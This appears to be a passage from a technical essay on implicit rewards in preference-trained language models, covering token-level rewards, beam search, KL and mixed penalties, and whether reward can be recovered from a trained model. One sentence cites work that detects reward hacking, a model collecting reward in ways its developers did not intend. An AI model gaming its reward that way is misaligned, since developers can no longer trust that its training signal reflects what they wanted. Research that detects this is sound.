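Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into a summary of a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the post from entry level to management. The implicit reward of a trained model was low at the wrong words and changed little elsewhere. They present this as early, qualitative evidence that the method can locate mistakes. The result fits the theory, because the implicit reward measures how much each token changes the prospects of the response. But a reward given only at the end of the response would produce the same model.

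They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step. They argue that this amounts to searching for a response with a high reward, where the reward includes the reference model's log-probability. Keeping five candidates improved win rates by 10–15%, while keeping more produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. The implicit reward therefore seems least reliable for the unusual responses that a thorough search finds.

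The choice among shaped rewards doesn't matter for a model that only writes, because appending a token works the same way in every text. It can matter for a model that converses or uses tools, because the next state then includes a reply from the person or tool, and a shaped reward may give wrong predictions if those replies change.

### Recent work and the regulariser it assumes

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the token-level view to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. It proves that this training is equivalent to a reduced, undiscounted form of the IQ-Learn objective. IQ-Learn assumes that the demonstrator, here whoever wrote the examples, is entropy-regularised. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities then give the reward up to shaping, and the paper selects one version by measuring rewards relative to a baseline.

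Most preference-based training still uses a KL penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes KL as the standard penalty and f-divergences as a generalisation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the chi-squared version as a more aggressive alternative.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a tool for probing learned reward models, and *IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive version to detect reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in ways its developers did not intend. The results can be distorted if the analyst assumes the wrong penalty. In the two-response example, an analyst who assumes KL for a model trained with the mixed penalty would estimate a true gap of 2 as 1.04, and a gap of 10 as 8.

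### Imperfect training and unseen responses

The formulas assume that training has reached the optimum. *f-PO* (2024) points out that this is not guaranteed, especially early on. At the start, the model equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero regardless of what the developers are rewarding. If the true reward gap between two responses is 2 and training stops when the better one has a probability of 75% instead of the optimal 88%, the implicit gap is 1.10.

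The analyst can't detect this from the model alone, because any model that gives every response positive probability is optimal for its own implicit reward, just as a demonstrator is optimal for its gradient reward.

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, that response's reward could be anything. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but rare responses cause a similar problem because people never compare them.

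Huang and colleagues construct a case with four responses. A safe response has reward ½ and probability ½ under the reference model. For a dataset of ten comparisons, two rare responses each have probability 1/20, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response also has reward 0. There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the comparisons can't show which of the two has reward 1.

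If training settles on the wrong reward and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised model gives the bad response 94% of the time, compared with 26% under the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty makes the mistake much less harmful, but an analyst would recover the same wrong reward from either model.
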